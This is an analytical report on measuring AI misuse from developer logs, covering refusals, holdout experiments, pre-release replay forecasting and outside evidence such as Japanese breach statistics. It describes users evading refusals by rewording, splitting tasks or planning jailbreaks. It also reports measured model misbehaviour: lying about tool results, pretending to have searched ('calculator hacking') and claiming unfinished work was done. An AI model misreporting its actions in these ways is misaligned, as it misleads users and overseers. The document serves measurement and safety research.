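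Deshmukh and colleagues also looked for jailbreaks, meaning wording intended to get round a model's rules. In 83% of the chains of edited prompts that contained a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt. They took this to mean that people usually plan jailbreaks in advance instead of adding them after a refusal. But their method linked prompts only if the texts overlapped substantially. If someone rewrote a refused prompt from scratch and added a jailbreak, the new version would have started a new chain with the jailbreak in its opening prompt, so the true share of planned jailbreaks may be lower.

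Direct evidence about people who intend serious harm is still thin. Both of these studies use logs from people who agreed to publication. All of Deshmukh and colleagues' data and most of Kireyev's came from WildChat, and Hicke and Tomlinson found that its users differ from Bing Copilot's. Deshmukh and colleagues studied only fiction, and Kireyev's risky prompts include some as mild as a request for insults to use on neighbours. Experiments don't supply this evidence either. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, false answers and refusals. People were least satisfied with refusals, even compared with answers they rated as less accurate. But the refusals concerned missing knowledge, and the researchers didn't record what people would ask next.

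### Stop, reword, split or leave

A person with a harmful aim can respond to a refusal in four main ways, and each leaves different traces in the log.

| Response | What the developer's log contains | Usual effect on flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A refused request, then nothing on the subject | Down |
| Reword | Several versions of one request | Up at first, down if people keep using wording that hides the purpose |
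| Spread the task over several requests | Requests that look ordinary one at a time | Down, unless the labeller reads them together |
| Go elsewhere | A refused request, then nothing on the subject | Down |

Developers need evidence from outside the log to tell whether a user has stopped or gone elsewhere. The difference matters because stopping prevents harm, while going elsewhere may only move it. The public logs are most informative about users who reword their requests. Evidence that users spread a task over several requests comes mainly from individual cases, such as the Russian-language operators who asked ChatGPT for malware piece by piece. No study described here measures how often people do this after a refusal.

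Someone may also combine these responses, for instance by rewording a request twice, leaving for a month and returning to ask for parts of it that look harmless. The log would then contain a burst of flags, a gap and a run of ordinary requests. A monthly chart would show misuse rising and then disappearing, even though the person's aim stayed the same.

### What a single request reveals

Developers keep changing how models refuse requests and what kinds of input they accept. Some of these changes make it harder to recognize a harmful request by its text, even when the user isn't trying to hide anything.

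Refusals have become less distinct from answers. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions, which allow the model to give a partial or high-level answer and leave out unsafe detail (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025). A user who gets a partial answer may be satisfied and stop, or may ask only for the missing part. That follow-up can be short and vague because the conversation already contains the background, so a labeller that sees it alone may miss the harm. A count of full refusals will also fall, even though the model is still withholding the dangerous part.

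Partial answers are also hard to label. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a classification of the ways models decline, includes implicit refusals that contain no refusal phrase, so a search of the log for "I can't help" would miss them. Judges that read the whole reply can disagree too. Kireyev's two automated judges agreed on 89% of first replies overall, but for GPT-4o-mini on ordinary traffic, the second judge classed as compliance 82% of the replies that the main label counted as refusals, probably because that model often declines softly. Estimates of how often models refuse vary accordingly. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) puts refusals at about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with many models. In Kireyev's data from the same collection, every model with a reported figure refused at least 6.3% of the time. The two analyses covered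 different samples, but the size of the gap suggests they also counted different things as refusals.

When a model has memory, a user's request may not contain all the information needed to judge it. If the memory already includes the fact that a user is writing to customers of a particular bank, the user may type only "now write one for the next person on the list." OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges that a request can look harmless until it is read alongside earlier conversations. OpenAI responded with safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in rare, serious cases. If a developer also gave such notes to its labeller, recall and the measured rate of misuse would probably rise on the day of the change. Because OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time, it might be impossible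 to relabel last year's conversations in the same way.

Voice users also repeat requests for reasons unrelated to refusals. Sano and colleagues found that when an assistant's error led to a repeated request, the error was in speech recognition 57% of the time. Someone who says the same thing three times may only be trying to get the assistant to recognize a name. If a developer introduces voice in the same month that it tightens refusals, retries will increase for both reasons. Analyzing voice and text users separately would help distinguish the two, as would checking whether the previous reply was a refusal or a response to a misheard request.

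Users who upload a file may type almost nothing with it. "Improve this" could refer to a job application or to a fraudulent letter. Zhu and colleagues set pasted material aside because it varied so much and its relation to the request was often unclear. That made sense for studying phrasing, but a misuse labeller needs both the file and the instruction. The file alone can mislead, because a bank employee who asks whether a scam letter is genuine may upload the same file as a fraudster who wants it improved. A developer that starts scanning files should treat the date it does so as a series break.

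One instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of steps. An instruction to test a website's security may be harmless until the agent reaches a site that the user doesn't own. A labeller given only the user's message will miss this harm because it lies in the agent's actions. If the developer instead counts every call to the model, one task can add hundreds of flags. Software can also resend a request automatically after a refusal. Hicke and Tomlinson found so much templated, apparently automated traffic in the later part of WildChat that they ended their main analysis before that period. A developer that counts retries should separate automated requests from typed ones, because one badly written script could otherwise look like many people persistently trying to get around refusals.

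### A thousand people who never change their minds

Suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful thing every month, and their aims never change. They all begin with a plain request. The labeller flags 90% of plain requests and 50% of reworded ones. Half of the people whose plain request is refused reword it once.

At first the model refuses 20% of plain requests. That means 200 refusals and 100 reworded requests, and the number of flags is

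1,000 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.5 = 950.

The developer then tightens its policy, and the model refuses 80% of plain requests. There are now 800 refusals and 400 reworded requests:

1,000 × 0.9 + 400 × 0.5 = 1,100.

Months later, half of the people have learned to begin with the reworded form, and they don't retry. The other 500 still begin with a plain request. Of these, 400 meet a refusal and 200 reword:

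500 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.5 = 800.

| | Before the change | Soon after | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Reworded requests | 100 | 400 | 700 |
| All harmful requests | 1,100 | 1,400 | 1,200 |
| Flags | 950 | 1,100 | 800 |
| Share of harmful requests flagged | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| People flagged at least once | 905 | 920 | 710 |

A developer that published its figures soon after the change would report a 16% rise in misuse. If it waited months, it would report a 16% fall from the original level, even though both reports would cover the same policy and the same 1,000 people with the same aims.

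The turning point is easy to find. If b is the share of people who begin with the reworded form under the strict policy, then

flags = 1,000 × (1.1 − 0.6b).

This equals the original 950 when b is 0.25, so if a quarter of the people have switched, the developer sees no change in flags and might conclude that the policy had no effect on how people behave. If more than a quarter have switched, it sees fewer flags than before it tightened the policy.

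Counting people instead of requests mostly removes the rise in flags after the change, but not the later fall. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that the labeller is equally likely to flag a plain request whether or not the model refuses it. Under that assumption, the number of people flagged rises by less than 2% after the change, because most people who retry already have a flag. It later falls by 23% because the labeller misses half of the people who start with the reworded form.

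The example leaves out people who stop for good or go elsewhere, and it also leaves out the way real labellers improve as developers learn the new wording. Either could change the size or timing of the movements. Refusals are meant to prevent misuse, and the flag count does not show how many of the 1,000 people got what they wanted.

### Signs that wording has changed

The fall from 1,100 flags to 800 could also be innocent. The count would have dropped by the same amount if 273 of the 1,000 people had lost interest and the rest had carried on as before. A developer can look for signs that distinguish the two cases.

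One measure is the number of retries per person. In the example, this rises from 0.1 before the policy to 0.4 soon after, then falls to 0.2 as people learn. If people had lost interest instead of learning, those who remained would still retry 0.4 times each. The denominator has to be everyone who made a harmful request, including people the labeller missed, so the developer must estimate it from a sample that human reviewers have checked. Dividing by the number of people who were refused would give 0.5 in all three periods and hide the change.

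Reworded requests make up 18% of flags soon after the change and 44% months later. If people had merely lost interest, the share would have stayed at 18%. At first, every reworded request follows a refusal, but later 250 of the 350 that the labeller flags come from people who used such wording from the start. A developer should therefore check whether similar wording increasingly appears without a prior refusal. It also needs to search across each user's conversations, because most of the edits that Deshmukh and colleagues traced spanned more than one conversation.

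The time between requests helps explain the earlier rise. Retries tend to cluster within minutes or hours on the same accounts, whereas new demand would bring more accounts. Researchers have used different time windows, and the choice affects which requests count as retries. Sano and colleagues looked at requests up to 30 minutes apart and excluded identical repeats and heavily altered versions, so their rule would miss retries of either kind. Even within these limits, 39% of their pairs involved no error, as when someone asked about today's weather and then tomorrow's. A developer should compare how often short gaps follow refusals with how often they follow ordinary answers, and treat only the excess as a response to the refusal.

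It also helps to follow accounts created before the policy change separately from newer ones. If the new wording spreads among the old accounts, people have adapted. If it appears mainly among new accounts, it may come from different people with different habits, although some of the accounts could belong to banned users who have returned.

The most useful check is to measure the labeller's recall separately for plain and reworded requests. A few dozen confirmed examples of each would be enough to tell 90% recall from 50%. Finding those examples is harder, since the labeller misses half of the reworded ones. Reviewers could start with later requests from accounts that had been refused, but they would also need a random sample to find people who used the new wording from the start and were never refused.

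With both recall figures, the developer can correct the final count:

450 ÷ 0.9 + 350 ÷ 0.5 = 500 + 700 = 1,200 harmful requests.

If it instead divided all 800 flags by the original overall recall of 86%, it would estimate about 926. That is 23% too low and would look like a real decline from the original 1,100. The correct figure, 1,200, is higher than 1,100 only because the number of people who ask twice has risen from 100 to 200.

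## Separating product effects from real changes in misuse

Even an accurate count of harmful requests does not show why the count changed. When it rises after a launch, a developer may want to subtract the launch's effect before comparing months. That is correct only if the launch changed what the log shows without changing how much harm occurs.

Suppose a chatbot gains an image editor, and its measured fraud rate rises from 20 to 30 cases per 10,000 users. In 4 of the extra 10 cases, people uploaded forged documents and asked for help with them. This was just as common before the launch, but the developer missed it because it only began scanning uploads on launch day. In the other 6 cases, people used the new editor to forge bank statements, which the chatbot could not do before. The developer should add the 4 to the earlier figure and compare 24 with 30, a rise of 25%. If it removed all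 10 because the launch had caused them, its chart would show no change and hide the new forgeries.

One way to separate product effects from real changes in misuse is to imagine that the developer had made the same change but kept no logs. The banks that accepted forged statements would still lose money, so those 6 cases belong in the trend. Likewise, if stricter refusals stop people from getting fake letters, the fall in harmful answers is real, and adjusting for the new policy would wrongly remove it from the trend.

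The forgers may have wanted fake statements for years, so none of this shows that users have become less honest. A developer that wants to track users' intentions should report the 6 cases separately, as an effect of the editor.

### Keeping some users on the old version

The strongest evidence about a launch comes from releasing it to users in random order while a randomly chosen holdout group stays on the old version. School terms, news stories and a rival's price cut affect both groups in the same way, so the gap between them in any week measures the launch's effect on the logged misuse rate. The change in the holdout group over time shows the trend without the launch. Reviewers still have to check samples from both groups to find out whether a gap reflects real harm or the labeller's mistakes.

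A staged release gives much weaker evidence if users aren't randomly assigned to versions. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, the July versions stayed in use in two of its products, Codex and Work. The old and new versions were running at the same time, but comparing them would partly mean comparing programmers with other users.

Random assignment also gives a fair comparison only if the version one account gets does not affect behaviour on another. People with several accounts break this condition. Suppose 1,000 of a million users misuse the model, and a 5% holdout keeps the old version. The holdout contains about 50 of the misusers, and the other 950 get a new version that refuses more. If 19 of those 950 find that a second account still has the old version and switch to it, the number of misusers in the holdout rises from 50 to 69. That 38%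 increase makes the new version look better than it is. Assigning all accounts that share a device or payment card to the same version would reduce the problem, but it would miss careful offenders, who use a different device and card for each account.

An experiment can also mislead if it ends before users have finished adapting to a change. In the earlier example of 1,000 people facing stricter refusals, flags rose at first and fell below their original level months later, so a two-week experiment would have found only the rise. To detect the later fall, the developer would have to keep the holdout for months and add a random share of new accounts so that it doesn't end up containing only long-standing users. A holdout that long is reasonable for a new voice feature but hard to justify for a safety improvement, because the people in it would go without the protection.

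If several launches happen at once, a single holdout measures only their combined effect. The developer can instead assign each launch to users separately. With two launches, some users get both, some get one and some get neither. This works for two or three launches, but adding more soon makes the groups too small to measure rare harms.

### How many users a rare harm requires

For two equal groups with true rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of users needed in each group is

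n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing a rate of 0.10% from 0.12% takes about 430,000 users per group, even if the labeller makes no errors. If the harm is ten times rarer, detecting the same relative rise takes about 4.3 million per group. When nearly everyone else has the new version, a holdout of about 200,000 users would be enough to distinguish 0.10% from 0.12%, because the much larger group adds almost no uncertainty.

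An imperfect labeller makes this worse. With a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, the measured gap shrinks from 0.020 to 0.012 percentage points, and each group needs about 1.3 million users. Running the experiment longer may not help, because the same few people may offend every week. Labelling is also expensive. If 860,000 users have 20 conversations each, the developer has to label 17 million conversations to compare two versions once.

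Pinterest reduced this cost with a method that Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, describe. Labelling every group in every experiment would have taken roughly a billion labels per category per year. Instead, Pinterest sorts items into bands by risk score. It uses its daily labelled sample to estimate what share of each band truly belongs to the category, and applies those shares to every experiment:

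rate in a group = sum over bands of (share of the group's views in the band) × (share of the band that belongs to the category).

The share of views in each band comes from the logs, so a new experiment needs no new labels. Pinterest has used the method since January 2026 and now applies it to about 100 experiments a day, including a company-wide holdout.

In one of these experiments, ordinary labelling found a category in 3.83% of views in the control group and 3.67% in the treatment group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The score-based method produced a daily figure for each group, and the treatment group's was consistently lower, by 4.2% on average. This difference was highly significant in a test that counts the days on which each group is lower. Xu and colleagues ran the same test on a redesigned menu icon, which should not have affected what people saw, and found no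 effect.

One check of this kind is reassuring but not enough for tracking misuse, because the test treats each day as separate evidence even though the groups contain the same people throughout. If chance puts three prolific fraudsters in one group, that group will have the higher misuse rate day after day. A developer should therefore also run the comparison for several weeks before the launch, when both groups still have the same version.

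Estimates based on the scores can also exaggerate an effect. In another experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores in two categories. Ordinary labelling showed falls of 19% and 24%, while the score-based method showed falls of 27% and 36%. The filter and the estimate used the same scores, and the items that replaced the filtered ones may have belonged to the categories more often than their low scores implied.

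The method assumes that a given score means the same thing in both groups. Xu and colleagues warn that this can fail between subjects, since art may be more likely to be AI-generated than home decoration with the same score. A chatbot's new feature could break the assumption more severely. Suppose 0.3% of conversations on the old version have high risk scores, and 40% of those are harmful. The new version adds a fiction feature, after which 0.6% have high scores and 20% of those are harmful. In both versions, high-scoring harmful conversations make up 0.12% of the total. If the developer pools equal-sized groups from the two versions to estimate the share of high-scoring conversations that are harmful, it gets 27%. Applying that share to each version gives estimated rates of 0.08% and 0.16%, so the additional high-scoring stories make harm seem to have doubled. Separate labelled samples from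 each version would show the error.

### Joining the old series to the new one

Once everyone has the new version, the old series ends. To continue the series, a developer needs an overlap period in which it measures both versions. If it is also replacing its labeller, it should run both labellers on the same conversations during the overlap.

Suppose that during a staged release the old version shows 12 cases per 10,000 users and the new one shows 18. After full release, the figure is 21. The developer can splice the series by converting the later figure to the old scale:

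21 × 12 ÷ 18 = 14.

On the old scale, misuse has risen from 12 to 14, or about 17%. The new version's count rose by the same percentage, from 18 to 21, so the conversion affects only comparisons with dates before the overlap period. If the old version had shown 10 cases one year before the release, the spliced series would run 10, 12, 14, a rise of 40%.

Even the 17% rise is uncertain because the number of cases is small. If 100,000 users had the new version during the staged release, a rate of 18 per 10,000 is only 180 cases. If a million users were measured afterwards, the 95% range for the rise would run from roughly zero to 36%.

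The calculation also assumes that the new version always shows 1.5 times as many cases as the old one would. That is justified if, for example, the new labeller catches 90% of cases where the old one caught 60%, and neither flags harmless conversations. But if the 6 extra cases are false positives, their number should stay about the same when misuse rises, because the number of harmless users barely changes. The developer should then subtract 6 instead of dividing by 1.5, which makes the later figure 15 on the old scale, a rise of 25%.

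A constant ratio also fails when the launch affects some people more than others. Suppose 80% of users type and 20% speak. Typists have 10 cases per 10,000 on either version, while voice users have 20 on the old version and 50 on the new one. The overall rates are 12 and 18, as before. If voice users then grow to 27.5% and nothing else changes, the new version's rate is 21. The old version's rate would have been 12.75, so the rise on the old scale is 6%, all from the change in the mix of users. The developer can avoid this error by converting each group separately.

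The biggest risk is that the splice removes real harm. Suppose the developer runs both labellers on both versions during the overlap and gets these rates per 10,000 users:

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old labeller | 12 | 14.4 |
| New labeller | 15 | 18 |

The new labeller multiplies the rate by 1.25 and the new product multiplies it by 1.2, but only the labeller's effect is certain to be a measurement change. Correcting for the labeller lowers the rate from 21 to 16.8, which is a 40% rise since the old product. Correcting for the product as well lowers it to 14, a 17% rise. If reviewers find that the new product makes fraud easier, 40% is the better estimate of the change in harm.

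| What explains the jump from 12 to 18 | Later figure on the old scale | Rise from 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement, with a larger effect on voice users | 12.75 | 6% |
| Measurement, with the same ratio for everyone | 14 | 17% |
| Measurement, with a fixed number of false positives | 15 | 25% |
| A new labeller (× 1.25) and more real harm (× 1.2) | 16.8 | 40% |
| More real harm only | 21 | 75% |

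Every row is consistent with the same three published numbers, so a developer that publishes a spliced series should also publish the original figures, the ratio and the reason for choosing that ratio.

### Replaying conversations before a release

Replay needs no holdout, because the developer runs old requests on the new model. It can test a model before anyone uses it, but it assumes that the old requests resemble those the new model will receive and that the test setup works like the real product. The largest published test of these assumptions is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer.

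The researchers picked user messages at random and deleted everything after each one in its conversation. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model judged whether the reply fell into any of 20 categories. Some categories covered banned content, such as help with violent crime, and others covered misaligned behaviour, such as lying about the results of a web search. The share of bad replies was the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same judge to real traffic.

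Replay predicted the direction of change more often than OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use requests that have caused trouble before and cover nine types of banned content. In the 13 comparisons where a category's real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed any test, so the tests predicted no change. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with smaller changes, replay was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

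Replay did not beat the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was not significantly better (p = 0.66). The researchers registered this comparison in advance, revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the results, and later corrected an error that had favoured replay. Replay was not significantly better before or after either change.

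The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
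| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which a no-change forecast would have missed. It beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This pattern is encouraging, but a developer doesn't know before a release which categories will change, and a no-change forecast will inevitably do badly on the ones that do.

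Replay's worst prediction was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, ending 21 times as high as the forecast. The median error was much smaller, at 1.5-fold, according to OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

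### Changed conversations or a faulty test

A forecast can miss because people talk to the new model differently or because the test setup differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after the release by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations on GPT-5.4. The people, requests and model were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap came from the test setup. The total error splits into two parts:

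forecast ÷ real rate = (forecast ÷ replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's own conversations ÷ real rate).

The first bracket contains the effect of changed conversations, since the forecast used GPT-5.2's conversations and the comparison used GPT-5.4's, with the same model answering both in the same setup. The second contains the effect of the test setup. The two errors can partly cancel, so an accurate forecast does not prove that both are small.

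The test setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault, which they have since fixed, was that the test used different software from ChatGPT to generate replies. This is good news for forecasting a new model's failures, because a developer can repair its own software. But a 2.5-fold error is still large for tracking misuse. It would hide the 17% rise in the splicing example, and it arose between two similar models in the same product.

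A developer could adapt this method to study misuse. Suppose the old model gave 10 harmful answers per 10,000 of January's requests, and the new model gives 6 on the same requests and 9 on July's. The new model cut harmful answers by 40%, and the change in requests raised them by 50%. Comparing only the old model in January with the new model in July would show a fall from 10 to 9 and hide both effects. As the experiment with image prompts showed, the split can depend on which change the analyst counts first, so the developer should also run July's requests on the old model.

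Requests can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the typical category often varied more within one release than from one release to the next, although the largest changes were bigger between releases. The mix of conversations may have shifted during a release, and OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The researchers could not separate these causes. Chance may have contributed too. If the weekly rates came from the same samples, GPT-5's 200,000 conversations over 14 weeks would give about 14,000 a week, and a failure with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear less than once a week on average.

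A difference between the weeks before and after a launch is weak evidence that the launch caused it. The researchers suggest replaying the most recent conversations, because they had drawn theirs from a longer period and some may have been out of date.

### What replay leaves out

These rates measure how the model behaves, not what users intend. The study also replaced only one reply at a time. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve forecasts of the model's failures. But in misuse, users often reword a refused request in the next turn, and replay cannot show what they would have typed.

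Like OpenAI Signals, the sample excluded business accounts, Codex, the API and users who had opted out of training. Williams and colleagues also excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's own employees and any conversation with an attached file. The method is also unsuited to tracking rare harms, since OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

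A major new feature is the hardest case. If a chatbot gains an image editor, none of the previous month's conversations will contain a request to edit a bank statement. Williams and colleagues say their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden, large change in what the model can do.

Agents add a further difficulty because each action depends on files, websites and the results of earlier actions. Letting an unreleased agent act on real systems could cause the harm that the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. They then asked a judge to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator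 could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only versions of online services.

OpenAI now uses the method for new agents, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on employees' Codex tasks. OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about the model, but OpenAI's employees are unlikely to resemble people who want to use a coding agent for crime.

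### Replay without private logs

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat could replace them. They replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

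Average accuracy can hide very large errors in some categories. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts based on WildChat conversations fell within about 11-fold of the real rate. For six categories linked to agents, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done, errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The WildChat conversations did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at close to its real rate, even though they long predate that model.

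Outsiders also can't see the reasoning that some models produce before they answer. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the judge, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could have been due to chance.

Because WildChat's conversations never change, a researcher can run them on each new model with the same judge and know that any difference in the results did not come from new users. This is useful for checking a developer's claim that a new model gives fewer harmful answers. But researchers cannot use WildChat to tell whether people ask for more harmful things than they did in 2024.

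### Comparing a category with ones the launch did not affect

If a developer released a feature to everyone at once and kept no holdout, it can still compare the months before and after, using categories that the feature should not have affected as controls. Suppose it adds file uploads, and fraud rises from 40 to 60 cases per 10,000 users. Over the same months, requests for malware, which people type as text, rise from 10 to 12. If fraud would also have risen by 20% without uploads, it would have reached 48, so the developer attributes the other 12 cases to the launch. As a ratio,

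(60 ÷ 40) ÷ (12 ÷ 10) = 1.25.

The method assumes that fraud and malware would have changed in the same proportion without the launch. The developer can check whether they did so in earlier months, though a past pattern may not continue. The launch may also affect malware, the control. If uploads attract programmers, some of them may ask for malware, and the calculation will then underestimate the effect on fraud. A new labeller that covers every category can also distort the comparison, because it may raise one measured rate by 50% and another by 5%.

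This method works poorly when a new model is released, because the model can change the rate of almost every kind of harmful answer. Williams and colleagues report that the rate of harassment in ChatGPT's replies rose 2.2-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Graphic violence rose about 1.5-fold, unsafe answers about self-harm barely changed, and help with violent wrongdoing fell by 44%. An analyst would conclude that the release had multiplied harassment by 1.5 using graphic violence as the control, 2.2 using self-harm, or 3.9 using violent wrongdoing. None of the three is a valid control, because the new model could have affected them all.

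Several controls are safer than one, provided the developer chooses them before looking at the results. If text-only malware, phishing and harassment all rise by 15% to 20% while fraud rises by 50%, a general increase in misuse probably doesn't explain the whole rise in fraud. The developer should also compare the jump at launch with ordinary week-to-week changes, since a 50% rise means little if fraud often moves that much without a launch.

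If two launches affect the same category on the same day, no choice of controls can separate their effects. Suppose uploads and a stricter fraud policy arrive together. Uploads may add 30 cases while the policy removes 10, but the logged rise of 20 would look the same if uploads had added 20 and the policy had done nothing. Releasing the policy a month later might let the developer see each effect, but it would expose people to preventable fraud in the meantime. To avoid that exposure, the developer could release both at once but delay uploads for a random group of users, so that everyone gets the stricter policy immediately.

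## Checking the logs against outside evidence

Holdouts, replays and control categories depend on the developer's records. If a kind of misuse never reaches the logs, or the labeller always misses it, none of these methods will find it. An outside measure is evidence of harm gathered independently of the developer's logs and classifiers. Google could have recalibrated Flu Trends against the CDC's figures, but AI developers have to use whatever other organisations collect for their own purposes, such as fraud statistics and notices of data breaches.

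### What makes an outside measure useful

An outside measure should be independent of the developer's classifiers, keep the same definition over time and cover the same harm as the trend it checks. Few measures meet all three conditions.

Reports to NCMEC, for example, are not independent evidence, because OpenAI files many of them itself. A better OpenAI classifier would raise both the company's own count and NCMEC's total.

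Misuse in the logs is often only weakly linked to outside records of the same harm. Suppose police record 10,000 letter frauds a month, and criminals wrote 300 of the letters with one developer's model. If those 300 letters become 600, the police total rises by only 3%, which ordinary monthly variation could hide. The rise might also come months after the requests in the log, because victims take time to notice a fraud and report it.

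| Outside measure | Independent of the developer? | Stable definition? | Same harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim reports | Yes | Forms change, and publicity brings in more reports | Victims see the fake letter but rarely know how the criminal wrote it |
| Breach notifications | Yes | Fairly stable until the law changes | They cover break-ins, whatever tools the attacker used |
| Police and fraud statistics | Mostly, though some cases begin with a developer's referral | Offences change slowly, recording practices faster | They cover fraud by any method |
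| Victim surveys | Yes | Stable if the questions stay the same | They include unreported fraud, but victims still can't identify the model |
| Tips from other companies | Only if the tip did not start with the developer's own data | No, partners look for different things each month | Often, because a tip can name the accounts involved |

The measures most independent of the logs tend to provide the least information about a particular model. Surveys also need large samples. If 2% of people lose money to fraud each year, a survey of 30,000 people will find about 600 victims. Sampling alone gives that count a margin of error of about 8%, which is too imprecise to check a modest change at one developer.

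Some victims paste a suspicious message into the chat and ask whether it is a scam, which leaves evidence in the logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. A rise in such questions could be an early sign of more fraud, including fraud by people who use other models. But a count of these questions isn't an outside measure, because it depends on the developer's labeller to distinguish people checking for scams from people committing them.

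### Japan's 830 reports

Attacks on companies in autumn 2026 gave developers an unusually large change to compare with their logs. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. As Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) explains, the commission released preliminary statistics for the first time as the number of leaks grew. The commission's summary, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), gives these figures for unauthorised access:

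| Month of first report, 2026 | Reports | Reports per day | More than 1 million people affected | Number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was five times September's, but attacks may not have increased fivefold. When someone breaks into a supplier that holds personal data for another company, both may report the same event. One attack on a supplier with hundreds of clients could therefore lead to hundreds of reports.

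A later case shows how large this effect could be. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) reports that an attack on 13 November on KARTE, a service run by Plaid, led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, this one attack would add more reports to the commission's count than the 2,094 it received between 1 April and 16 October. A private survey by MM Research Institute counted only 237 breaches in all of November, so it can't have counted each affected company separately. A count that did could be about ten times as high, and both could be accurate.

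On 7 October, in the middle of the 16 days, the commission issued a public alert about large leaks. The alert may also have increased the number of reports by prompting companies to check their systems or to report doubtful cases sooner. Companies must report even possible leaks, and the figures are provisional. The share of reports with an unknown number of victims rose from 6% in August to 24% in October, which suggests that many companies were reporting before they knew much about the leaks.

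Even so, the rise was probably real. It began months before the alert, and breaches affecting more than a million people went from 5 in all of September to 22 in 16 days. If a single attack on a supplier had produced 500 of the 830 reports, the remaining 330 would still have arrived at twice September's daily rate. Tokyo Shoko Research's count of leaks and losses announced by listed companies and their subsidiaries also reached a record, according to ScanNetSecurity's *上場企業の個人情報漏えい事故 過去最多更新* (2026). One breach can appear in both counts, but duplicate reports would not affect Tokyo Shoko Research's count in the same way as the commission's.

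### Britain's "marked rise"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a similar change in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. This evidence is more specific to AI than the Japanese table, which doesn't separate attacks that used AI from others. But it includes no count or baseline, so a developer can compare only the direction and rough timing of the rise with its own trend.

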